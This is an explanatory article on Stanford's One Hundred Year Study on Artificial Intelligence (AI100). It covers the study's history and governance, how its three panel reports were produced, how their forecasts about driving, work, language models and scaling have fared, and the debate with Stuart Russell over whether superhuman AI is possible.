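# Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)

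## How the study was founded and how its reports are made

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a long-term study of AI and its effects on people and society. Stanford University hosts it, and its endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. A Standing Committee of scholars with rotating membership oversees the project and recruits a Study Panel of experts about every five years to report on the state of the field. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out on September 1, 2016, from a panel led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. The second, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021, from a panel chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on November 10, 2026, from a panel chaired by Michael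 Wooldridge of the University of Oxford.

The latest title contains the terms "generative AI" and "scaling". Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, gives the panel's definition of scaling as building AI with ever more computing power and data. Neither term appears in the 2014 memo that set out the study's plan.

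In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the Standing Committee named two features that it believed no other study combined: the authors professionally build AI systems or study their influence, and the reports form a series that should run for at least a hundred years. Choosing such authors brings expertise but risks a shared professional outlook. The long series is an advantage only if later panels revisit what earlier panels wrote, and the committee did not settle on a way to make them do so until the second report.

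### The AAAI panel and the move to Stanford

AI100 grew out of a smaller, one-year study of long-term AI futures. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned that study in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were AI researchers from several institutions and scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. One group examined disruptive advances that might come soon. Another examined more speculative long-term outcomes, including the pace of progress and the control of AI systems, and a third examined ethical and legal problems. In February 2009 the members met for three days at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, to compare findings, and a short report followed.

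The participants were on the whole optimistic about AI's effects on society, according to *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). A slide deck, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), gives their more specific conclusions. For the near term, the panel advised preparing for a jump in the competence of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It also warned of "criminal AI" and new threats to privacy. Members disagreed about how worrying the rise of a superintelligence would be in the longer term, but they saw a need for research on how to specify and control the behavior of AI systems. The legal and ethical findings covered liability for autonomous systems and the problem of getting machines to learn and represent human values.

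Progress with neural networks sped up sharply from about 2012, and Horvitz drew up the slides after that. The advice about machine learning looks prescient, but people summarizing in hindsight tend to keep the warnings that came true.

The panel saw value in repeating the exercise. Horvitz went further and argued for a permanent program, because many of the questions were too large for a single study and a series could build up an archive for later scholars. He decided a university would be the most stable host and approached colleagues at Stanford in early 2014. Stanford accepted that June. Horvitz cited the university's long record in AI research and its strength in related fields, from decision science and biomedical informatics to law, philosophy and neuroscience, as reasons for choosing it. John Hennessy, then Stanford's president, said the university felt "obliged and qualified to host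 a conversation" about how AI would affect coming generations.

Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded the endowment, which is to last, according to Horvitz's slides, "for as long as Stanford exists." The Standing Committee therefore does not need to raise money before each report. For the first few years, Horvitz was the study's designer, its donor and a member of its governing committee, while working for a company with a large commercial interest in AI. He left the committee in 2019.

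### The framing memo

Horvitz's 2014 text, known within AI100 as the framing memo, lists eighteen topics as a sample of what the panels might follow. Some concern benefits: the main opportunities for AI, the delays in bringing useful systems into hospitals and schools, collaboration between people and machines, and ways for machines to make up for weaknesses in human cognition. A larger group concerns effects on institutions and public life: privacy, democracy and freedom, law, ethics, economics, warfare and criminal uses. Others are closer to science and philosophy, such as neuroscience, the philosophy of mind, and the psychology of living with smart machines. The list also includes public communication and the safety of autonomous systems. The first topic is technical trends and surprises, under which Horvitz asked how well researchers had predicted past advances in AI.

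Horvitz gave loss of control of AI systems its own entry in the memo, describing the fear that superintelligent systems might act against human wishes and threaten humanity. Researchers now usually discuss this fear as existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research could make them less likely. He left the answer open in that entry, but his leanings show elsewhere in the memo. He thought that delays and missed opportunities in using AI would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and in the entry on communication he raised the possibility that anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop valuable research. A panel could therefore satisfy the memo by either investigating the danger or reassuring the public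 about it.

Under Horvitz's plan, a Standing Committee with rotating membership would recruit a Study Panel every five years and could give it terms of reference. The panel would work for about a year and publish its assessments and recommendations in a report. The committee would then share the findings with the people and organizations that could use them, and a digital archive at Stanford would keep the reports and deliberations open to the public. The timeline in Horvitz's 2016 slides runs to 2115.

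### The Standing Committee

The first Standing Committee had seven members. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, chaired it, and the other members included Horvitz and Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering. According to AI100, two members stepped down in 2017, two more in 2018 and Horvitz in 2019, so only Grosz and Altman remained of the original seven when the second report came out. By then the committee had grown to thirteen and added more people from ethics and the social sciences, such as the sociologist Judy Wajcman of the London School of Economics and the philosopher Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University.

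Stone, who had chaired the first Study Panel, was chair of the Standing Committee by the time of the second report. The committee's present chair, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, was a member while he was chair.

The framing memo also provides for a faculty director at Stanford to manage administration and programming. Altman has long done this kind of work. Littman's panel thanked him in 2021 for coordinating the committee and the panel, and he moderated the Stanford seminar on the 2026 report. AI100 is now based at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which opened five years after Stanford accepted Horvitz's proposal. Stanford HAI handles the administration, while the Standing Committee frames the questions and recruits the panel.

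### The 2016 charge: a North American city in 2030

Each report starts from a charge, the committee's written statement of what the panel should examine. The committee had expected to have several years to prepare the first report, but within months of the launch AI was attracting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule, and the haste affected the scope. The first panel's charge was to examine how AI might change daily life over the next fifteen years in a typical North American city. Cities were a sensible focus because a person living in one encounters many technologies. The charge was limited to North America because the panel didn't have time to do justice to the variety of cities elsewhere.

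The panel divided urban life into eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, health care, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each, it looked back to 2000 and forward to 2030. It concentrated on specialized systems, each built for one application, and gave little space to general intelligence, which it considered much further off. It did not cover military uses, although the framing memo lists them.

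Stone's panel described AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by the way people sense, learn, reason and act, but that usually work quite differently. It also used Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment." This definition is broad enough to put even a pocket calculator at the low end of a continuum of intelligence. The panel added that AI tends to lose credit for its successes, because people stop calling a technique AI once they are used to it. This matters for a study meant to measure progress over a century, because what people call AI keeps changing. An appendix covered the history of the field from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where it got its name, to the data-driven machine learning of the 2010s.

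### The 2021 charge: two workshops and twelve standing questions

Readers had noticed that the first report was narrow in geography and disciplines. In response, the Standing Committee commissioned two preparatory workshops, held in 2019, to bring in people from outside computer science. It circulated a call for proposals and funded two of the more than 100 it received from around the world.

The "Prediction in Practice" workshop covered AI systems that predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its organizers were interested in cases where the data and the models of behavior miss the social circumstances that shape people's decisions. The "Coding Caring" workshop examined the effects of AI on the work of people looking after one another, and the role of gender and labor relations in health care's need for innovation. According to AIhub's *One Hundred Year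 Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), an account of a conference session with several of the people involved, the workshops brought together academics, start-ups, caregivers and other practitioners. Some participants had built AI applications for high-stakes uses and could describe what it took to maintain them as part of a larger system.

Each workshop led to a question and a chapter in the 2021 report. One chapter examines how officials and organizations use AI predictions in high-stakes public decisions, and what policymakers should consider when adopting and governing such systems. The other discusses the challenges and opportunities of using AI in physical and emotional care. Two of the workshop organizers, Karen Levy of Cornell and Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh, later joined the Study Panel. The workshops also influenced the charge as a whole, which the committee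 titled "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions" and which covered the whole world rather than the cities of one continent.

The more lasting change was a set of twelve standing questions that later panels could answer afresh. AI100 credits the motive to a remark by Horvitz that it takes at least two points to define a line. In condensed form the questions are:

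1. Which pictures reflect important progress in AI and its influence?
2. What are the most important advances in AI?
3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenges?
4. How far has the understanding of human intelligence progressed?
5. What are the prospects for more general AI?
6. How has public sentiment toward AI changed, and how should experts inform the public?
7. How should governments act to ensure responsible development and use of AI?
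8. What roles should universities and industry play in developing AI and in studying its effects?
9. What are the most promising opportunities?
10. What are the most pressing dangers?
11. How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships?
12. Does building human ways of thinking into AI systems work as an engineering strategy in the long run?

The fifth question raises the topic of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. The twelfth question concerns an old dispute among AI engineers, some of whom try to build in knowledge of how people reason while others rely on general learning methods and more data.

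None of the twelve questions calls for a date, a probability or a measurement. Two panels can answer the same question and still leave a reader unsure how far their views differ, so following the line that Horvitz had in mind will mean comparing essays. The committee can get numbers from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data that began within AI100 and is now an independent initiative at Stanford HAI. The 2016 report predates the questions, but under the charge, Littman's panel was to annotate that report's text and mark what had changed.

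### The 2026 charge: the same questions and two longer studies

Wooldridge's panel was the first to inherit the standing questions, and it answered all twelve. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel also compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. Instead of workshop questions, the report has two longer studies, one on geopolitics and one on scaling. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a seminar on the report, calls these studies "deep dives."

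In an interview with the German press service hpd, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), panel member Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin explained why scaling deserved this attention. He said AI researchers used to think that smarter machines would require new scientific insights, then discovered that scaling up existing ideas was enough to produce new abilities. This observation is directly relevant to the twelfth standing question, which the committee had framed before the scale of the change was apparent.

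### Who sits on the panels

The first two panels had seventeen members each, and the third has twelve. Most of the 2016 members were AI researchers, with a few scholars of law, political science, policy and economics who knew AI. The 2021 panel drew on a wider range of fields and included the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and two scholars of law, Ifeoma Ajunwa and Gillian Hadfield. Three members of the 2016 panel worked outside the United States, in Canada, India and Israel. Five members of the 2021 panel did, in Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan.

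The shift is clearer in 2026, when at least five of the twelve authors work outside the United States. Wooldridge works in Britain, and Toby Walsh's university is in Australia. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) lists three authors based in Germany: Rahwan, Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Constantin also names Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker.

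Most of the members have come from universities, but the panels have also included people from technology companies. The 2016 panel had members from Microsoft, Google's research lab X and the robot maker Rethink Robotics. The 2021 panel had members from Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI, which was then also one of the two employers of Stone, the Standing Committee's chair. Members from companies know things about deployed systems that academics often do not, but their employers stand to gain or lose from what a widely read report recommends.

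The two people who have served on consecutive panels are Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2016 and 2021), and Walsh (2021 and 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on the first panel, later moved to the Standing Committee, as Stone did.

### From first draft to release

Stone's panel had no precedent to follow. It chose its topics in online brainstorming sessions, drafted several sections during a full day of writing at the AAAI conference in February 2016, and revised them over the following months. At a final meeting in July, the members chose the main messages, which appear in the margins of the published report.

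The committee wrote the charge for Littman's panel in the summer of 2019, but the panel did not start work until the fall of 2020, a longer gap than the previous panel had. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, its members never met in person. Three professional writers and editors helped with the text. Members of the Standing Committee commented on everything from tone to single words, and the panel thanked Stone in particular for finding ways around its differences of opinion. His position was delicate because the committee he chaired had asked the panel to review the 2016 report, and he had led the work on that report. Nothing suggests that he softened the review, but the study's commissioners were more involved in the text than outside referees would have been.

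The 2026 panel went back to meeting in person. Rahwan told hpd that coordinating busy researchers across time zones was a major challenge. Some members met during a conference in Singapore, and the panel made most of its progress at an intensive writing workshop Wooldridge organized in Oxford early in the year. Many rounds of comments followed, again including the Standing Committee's. After publication, Wooldridge presented the findings at Stanford on November 18. Stanford HAI's announced program for the talk ended with the 2021 panel's predictions and the question of why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

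## Predictions about technology, daily life and work, and how they have held up

AI100's own panelists were among the insiders who underestimated scaling, but the way they forecast makes it hard to say by how much. Each Study Panel discusses what its members know and agrees on wording. It rarely gives probabilities, and its time frames are loose. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers the fifteen years to 2030, but most of its forecasts are for "the near future," "the coming years" or the whole period. One of its few specific dates is for robot arms, which the panel thought might become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025."

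The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that give probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a panel calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.36 if the reader takes "likely" to mean 60%, and 0.81 if the reader takes it to mean 90%. Conditions also make predictions harder to score. Stone's panel saw immense improvements in health care within reach, "provided these advances are not stymied by regulatory, legal, and social barriers," so it could attribute a lack of improvement to those barriers.

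AI100 has been ambivalent about having its predictions scored. In the preface to the 2016 report, the Standing Committee hoped that later readers would learn from the report's failures and successes as a prediction. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, described it instead as a catalyst for conversations about how society might shape the technology, a purpose a forecast can serve without coming true. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey of the field, follows the stricter practice of making predictions every year and later grading them. One of them, that the chipmaker Nvidia would fail to acquire the chip designer Arm, could be graded as simply right or wrong. Few AI100 forecasts can be, so a verdict on them depends on how one reads the wording, and those for 2030 have four years left to run.

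### Self-driving cars

Stone's panel expected transportation to change fastest. "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace," it wrote, citing an outside forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. It expected that cars would come to drive better than people, and that city-dwellers would then own fewer cars, live farther from work and spend their time differently. In its overview, the panel even described traffic jams and parking problems becoming obsolete by 2030.

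The panel was extrapolating from rapid progress. In 2004, no team finished the desert course that the US defense research agency DARPA set for driverless vehicles. By 2016, Google's cars had logged more than 1.5 million miles, and software was close to human performance at well-defined tasks such as recognizing and tracking objects. The panel expected better perception to lead to better planning and reasoning. It was less sure how safe the cars would have to be before the public accepted them, and whether people would drive more miles or fewer.

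Five years later, Littman's panel wrote in AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* that the optimistic predictions of rapid progress in fully autonomous driving "have failed to materialize." The panel thought the need for exceptional safety in complicated physical surroundings had made the problem harder and more expensive than expected. Driverless cars were operating in a few favorable places, such as Phoenix, where driving conditions were mild, and an area outside Beijing where remote drivers could take over.

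The evidence in late 2026 is more favorable to Stone's panel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an interest in that result, but its analysis covers about 180 times the distance Google's cars had driven when the panel wrote.

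Freeways have been harder for driverless cars. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but continued to serve city streets. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted. Stone's panel had warned that failures by self-driving cars would attract more attention than failures by human drivers, even if self-driving cars failed less often.

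"Soon" was therefore wrong if it meant 2020. The forecast about driving skill has held up well on city streets, though it took ten years. The forecast about cities has not held up, because half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year, is far too few to make parking obsolete. The panel was right to doubt that flying passenger vehicles would be common by 2030. In its section on home robots, the panel also warned against underestimating how hard it is to build reliable hardware for the market, and it mentioned self-driving cars by name. Applying that warning would have improved the transportation section.

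### Work, health care, schools and policing

*Employment and Workplace*, the section on jobs in AI100's 2016 report, predicts that AI will "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term" and create new kinds of work that are hard to imagine in advance. The panel thought it highly unlikely that machines would take all human jobs within a generation. In the long run, though, it thought that well-paid cognitive work might suffer even larger losses than factory work had, and that most people might not earn enough from their labor to live on. It named taxi and truck drivers among those at risk, and noted that software had already taken over parts of what first-year lawyers do. The panel gave no dates for the near term or the long run.

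The near-term forecast fits what the 2026 panel found. Organizational adoption of AI has reached 88%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), but Constantin reports that the panel found the economic effect does not appear in macroeconomic data. Large-scale replacement of whole occupations would probably show up there. The lack of a visible effect is weaker evidence about particular groups, such as first-time job seekers, because a national average can hide a bad job market for them.

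AI100's first panel was cautious about health care. It wrote that radiology would probably not be fully automated in the next fifteen years, but that software could sort scans by urgency or provide a second check. Radiologists would still have to look at the images, because the hard part is making fine judgments, such as whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer. The panel also criticized electronic health records for poor design and regulators for slow approvals. By 2021, according to AI100, imaging tools had moved from academic research into commercial projects, and some rivaled expert radiologists and pathologists. Major record systems included software that predicts when a patient is about to deteriorate. Littman's panel still described the use of AI in hospital operations as relatively low. The earlier panel had judged both the direction and the pace well, perhaps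 because AI researchers had already seen decades of disappointing results in medicine.

The panel similarly expected tutoring software, online courses and virtual reality to spread widely in schools without replacing teachers. It blamed their slow start on a lack of money and of evidence that they helped students learn. Four in five university students now use generative AI, according to Stanford HAI. The technology has spread as widely as the panel expected, but the panel had in mind subject-specific tutors that schools would buy after seeing proof that they worked. Students can instead use free, general-purpose chatbots without waiting for school funding or that proof.

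The panel predicted that by 2030 policing in the typical North American city would "rely heavily" on AI, including surveillance cameras that detect anomalies, drones, and software that predicts where crimes will happen and who may commit them. It worried that innocent people could come under suspicion but hoped that well-designed tools would reduce human bias. The technical part of this forecast was sound. By 2021, face recognition had improved significantly, and software that spots objects in live video was widely used to watch crowds. The panel did not foresee that some suppliers would withdraw. AI100's second panel reported that some companies had suspended their face-recognition services and that the creator of YOLO, a leading object-detection system, had stopped working on the technology because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. The first panel set no threshold for "rely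 heavily", so two people could disagree in 2030 about whether the same police department fit the forecast.

### What the 2016 panel expected of language technology

Stone's panel considered language processing one of the field's successes and described it as "quickly becoming a commodity" for widely spoken languages with plenty of data. Research was moving from systems that react to stylized requests toward systems that can hold a conversation. Many of the uses the panel expected are now common. They included real-time translation between speakers, assistants that could discuss a case freely with a physician, entertainment systems whose conversation would grow "progressively more human-like," and tools that would help amateurs compose music or choreograph a dance.

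The panel did not anticipate that one system could do many different tasks. It wrote that each application of AI "typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction." People now use a single large language model to translate, teach, write programs and draft letters. The error affected the whole report because the panel divided its forecasts into eight domains, each with its own technologies and obstacles, while a general tool can be adopted in many of them at once.

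The earlier panel expected people to concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression." According to Smith's list of takeaways from the 2026 report, AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. The earlier panel also expected drivers to be among the first affected, but this has so far taken longer than it predicted.

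These misses stemmed from the panel's technical judgment. The panel recognized that learning from large amounts of data had displaced older methods, such as logical reasoning over facts that programmers had written down. But it expected some of those methods to return once researchers ran into the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn everything from data. It also expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, though it allowed in the same passage that small improvements in methods, computing power or data could occasionally produce a "game-changing" application. That qualification fairly describes how language models developed. The panel was also unlucky in its timing, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design on which these models depend, in 2017, after the report came out.

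### The 2021 panel and the year before ChatGPT

Littman's panel could study the new systems directly. Its list of main advances highlighted language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. It also called generative adversarial networks a major breakthrough. In these, one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, so that each improves the other. AI100's *SQ1. What are some examples of pictures that reflect important progress* includes images that OpenAI's DALL-E made from the words "a stained glass window with an image of a blue strawberry." The panel noted that a web search found no such picture, which suggested the program was combining visual features in a new way rather than retrieving an existing image.

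The panel identified generative AI and some of its harms, including fake sexual images of real people, but was less successful in judging how useful the technology would be. It wrote that language models had no deep understanding of the texts they processed, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications," and that using them well meant finding tasks where partial mastery was good enough. It listed chatbots as one application, after translation, text classification, speech recognition and writing aids. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the report, and partial mastery proved good enough for a very large number of tasks.

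The panel's criticisms of language models were reasonable for 2021. The panel pointed out that models with superhuman scores on question-answering tests were relying on accidental patterns in the tests, and did much worse than people on questions that arise naturally. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* adds that GPT-3 often broke down in long passages or in conversation. This was accurate, but the panel did not estimate how quickly developers might fix it.

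The answer on grand challenges contains some of the clearest targets in the series. One is to build a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in the time human contestants get and with proofs that software can check in ten minutes. Another, RoboCup, is to field a robot team that can beat the World Cup soccer champions by 2050. A third is to build an "AI Scientist" that by 2050 can choose its own research goals and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Progress has been fastest in mathematics. Several leading models now meet or exceed human baselines in competition mathematics, according to Stanford HAI. The 2026 panel took the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition of AI's influence on science, but those prizes went to human researchers, and the challenge is to build a machine that works autonomously.

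The panel considered another challenge more inspiring than any of these: building machines that cooperate smoothly with people and respect their changing values. Gillian Hadfield, who led the work on this answer, described it in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* as a shift away from only trying to meet performance benchmarks. This goal makes progress harder to measure, but the panel had a good reason to choose it, because researchers who had tuned systems only for accuracy on existing datasets had overlooked racial and gender bias in the data.

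The panel had the crucial evidence about what would make AI more general. AI100 noted that performance appeared to follow a power law, continuing to improve as developers enlarged the model or its training data. In its simplest form, such a law is L = aC^(−b), where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%, so the gains are dependable but increasingly expensive. A forecaster who trusted the curve would have expected much better models from anyone willing to pay for them, although the curve does not show which new abilities will come with a lower error.

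The panel mentioned the curve but wrote that robust generality would "likely require" combining statistical learning with symbolic reasoning, that is, explicit manipulation of rules and facts. It based this partly on a comparison with human intelligence. People learn from a few examples and by analogy, and they understand cause and effect, while the models of 2021 needed enormous datasets and were poor at predicting how an intervention might change the world. The panel left open whether a system could learn good causal models from text alone. Both this panel and the previous one expected that progress would need help from older ideas, but scaling went further without them than either had thought.

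AI100's 2021 account of AI's economic and social effects also dealt mostly with specialized systems. For example, software was partly automating loan decisions by using consumer data that lenders had not traditionally considered. AI100 observed that this could open credit to new groups of people, or force people to adopt particular social behaviors to qualify. Recommendation software already strongly influenced which news, music and products people chose. Both effects were real, but the account gave readers little warning that office workers, artists and students would all be using the same tool within two years.

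### Whether scaling has reached its limits

Earlier panels missed the importance of scaling, but Wooldridge's panel credits it with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. It also thinks scaling is running into trouble. According to Constantin, the panel finds that developers are short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and inference-time compute, which means giving a model more time to reason by using computing power while it works on an answer as well as during training.

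Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports the claim about data. It finds that synthetic data, which AI systems generate, is still not replacing real data in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, for three years, but this figure is a weak guide because the leading companies have stopped disclosing it. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used in training, which has continued to rise even though developers may find it expensive.

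Twelve days after the report, OpenAI provided a sharper test by publishing figures on how well its successive models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The figures measure pretraining loss, the error L in the power law. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slower decline over time.

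The panel did not predict slower progress. The last takeaway in Smith's list is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Improvement well ahead of the scaling curve is also roughly what smarter algorithms would produce, since a better method lowers the error for the same computing power and data. The acceleration is therefore compatible with the panel's diagnosis and with one of the remedies the panel expected.

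It fits less well with the panel's view of where progress would come from, which Smith summarizes as a shift of the frontier "toward reasoning and inference-time compute." Pretraining was supposed to be running short of resources, but at OpenAI its progress has sped up. A falling loss does not by itself show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more computing power or data. The figures also cover only one company's models on one kind of text. If the gain came mainly from better methods, the panel was right about algorithms but too quick to look beyond pretraining. If it came mainly from more computing power and data, the limits were further off than the panel thought.

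### Whether AI is paying its way

The panel concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way." It sees no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Constantin reports that investment in data centers and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so these gains show how much money depends on AI paying off later.

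Revenue at the leading AI companies seems at first to contradict the panel. The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Annualized revenue projects a recent month's or quarter's sales over a full year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company has actually collected.

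Those sales are a cost to the customers, and a business that spends a million dollars on AI adds a million to Todd's figures whether or not it earns the money back. Rapid growth in sales suggests that many customers expect a benefit, and customers who keep paying for years have probably found one. But a company can also buy AI to keep up with its rivals or to experiment. In its chapter on the economy, Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, but that their spending on computing power is also rising significantly. Todd's figures show that people will pay for AI, but they don't contradict the panel's point about customers' returns.

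The panel's measures may miss some of the benefit to individuals. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year in consumer surplus by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and most of these tools are free or nearly so. Gross domestic product (GDP) records what people spend, so it captures little of this value. Stone's panel pointed out in 2016 that GDP measures digital goods badly and suggested looking at consumer surplus instead. Many users already benefit from AI by that measure, but the investors financing the data centers can't earn a return on this value unless they find a way to charge for more of it.

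## How the reports judged AI's dangers and the prospect of general intelligence

The panels' views of AI's dangers followed from what they expected the technology to do. Stone's panel thought each application of AI would need years of specialized work, and a machine that can do only one job is unlikely to threaten humanity. Littman's panel saw AI already influencing prison sentences and medical care, and looked for danger in those uses. By the time Wooldridge's panel wrote, one model could do many jobs, and software agents were carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

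### What the first panel ruled out

Stone's panel made its best-known statement about danger in the executive summary of the 2016 report, where it found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." It reasoned that no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" existed and that nobody was likely to build one in the near future. In the overview, the panel went further and wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

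That sentence combines a forecast with a claim about what is possible, and the two need different evidence. The panel had good evidence for a near-term forecast in existing systems and current research. In March 2016, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it could do nothing except play Go. To show that superhuman machines are impossible, the panel would have needed a reason that covers every possible design, such as a limit in physics or in the theory of computation, and it gave none. The human brain is a physical object, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence, and nothing known about evolution implies that it produced the best possible thinker.

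A more charitable reading is that the panel meant only the creatures in science-fiction films, since it wrote of a "race" of "robots" and hedged with "probably." But these were experts writing partly for the general public, and many readers would have taken the sentence to cover superhuman AI in any form.

The panel was mostly concerned about dangers that came from people. It thought near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people," but it expected people to use AI for harmful purposes. It worried about privacy, about biased data that could lead to discrimination, and about an unequal division of the gains from AI. It also foresaw AI systems doing things that would be crimes if a person did them, so courts would have to decide whom to hold responsible. As GeekWire later recalled, the panel acknowledged that AI and automation could disrupt society. It also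 worried that public fear and misunderstanding of AI could turn people against technology that might benefit everyone.

The panel's tone was calm because it wanted to give a sober account from people who worked on the technology, and it deliberately gave little weight to opinions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. The study's leaders also wanted to correct people's assumption that an AI that succeeds at one task can do others that seem related. Driving a car and folding laundry, for example, make different demands on reasoning and, at the time, needed different algorithms. In 2018 the leaders still regarded a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent as science fiction. Their point about driving and laundry accurately described the systems of the day. It supports the forecast about the near future but has no bearing on whether superhuman AI is possible.

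### Replies from Russell and other safety researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the sentence about superhuman robots in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He found it strange that they would do so during a period of rapid progress, and compared them to cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that they wanted to avoid an uncomfortable problem and defend their field against what felt like an attack.

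Russell was guessing about motives, but his main objection doesn't depend on them. If superhuman AI is possible and would be dangerous, denying that it can exist protects nobody. He gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine." The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction within a day of reading about the speech. The example shows that an expert's confidence is a poor substitute for preparation when the potential harm is very large, though one mistake doesn't show that expert denials are usually wrong.

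Russell argued that the right time to start work on controlling superhuman AI depends on how long a solution will take as well as how far away the danger is. If a solution takes thirty years and such AI might arrive in forty, there are only ten years to spare. This is an answer to anyone who would defend the panel by saying the danger was too distant to deserve much attention in 2016. The argument has less force if researchers can't do useful work on safety until they know what the dangerous systems will look like, which was a reasonable worry in 2016, when nobody knew which methods would lead to general systems.

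The disagreement became public within weeks of the report. Oren Etzioni, a member of Stone's panel and head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence and published the results in *MIT Technology Review*. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never." Etzioni concluded that the experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years." Three-quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, whereas the panel had written that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

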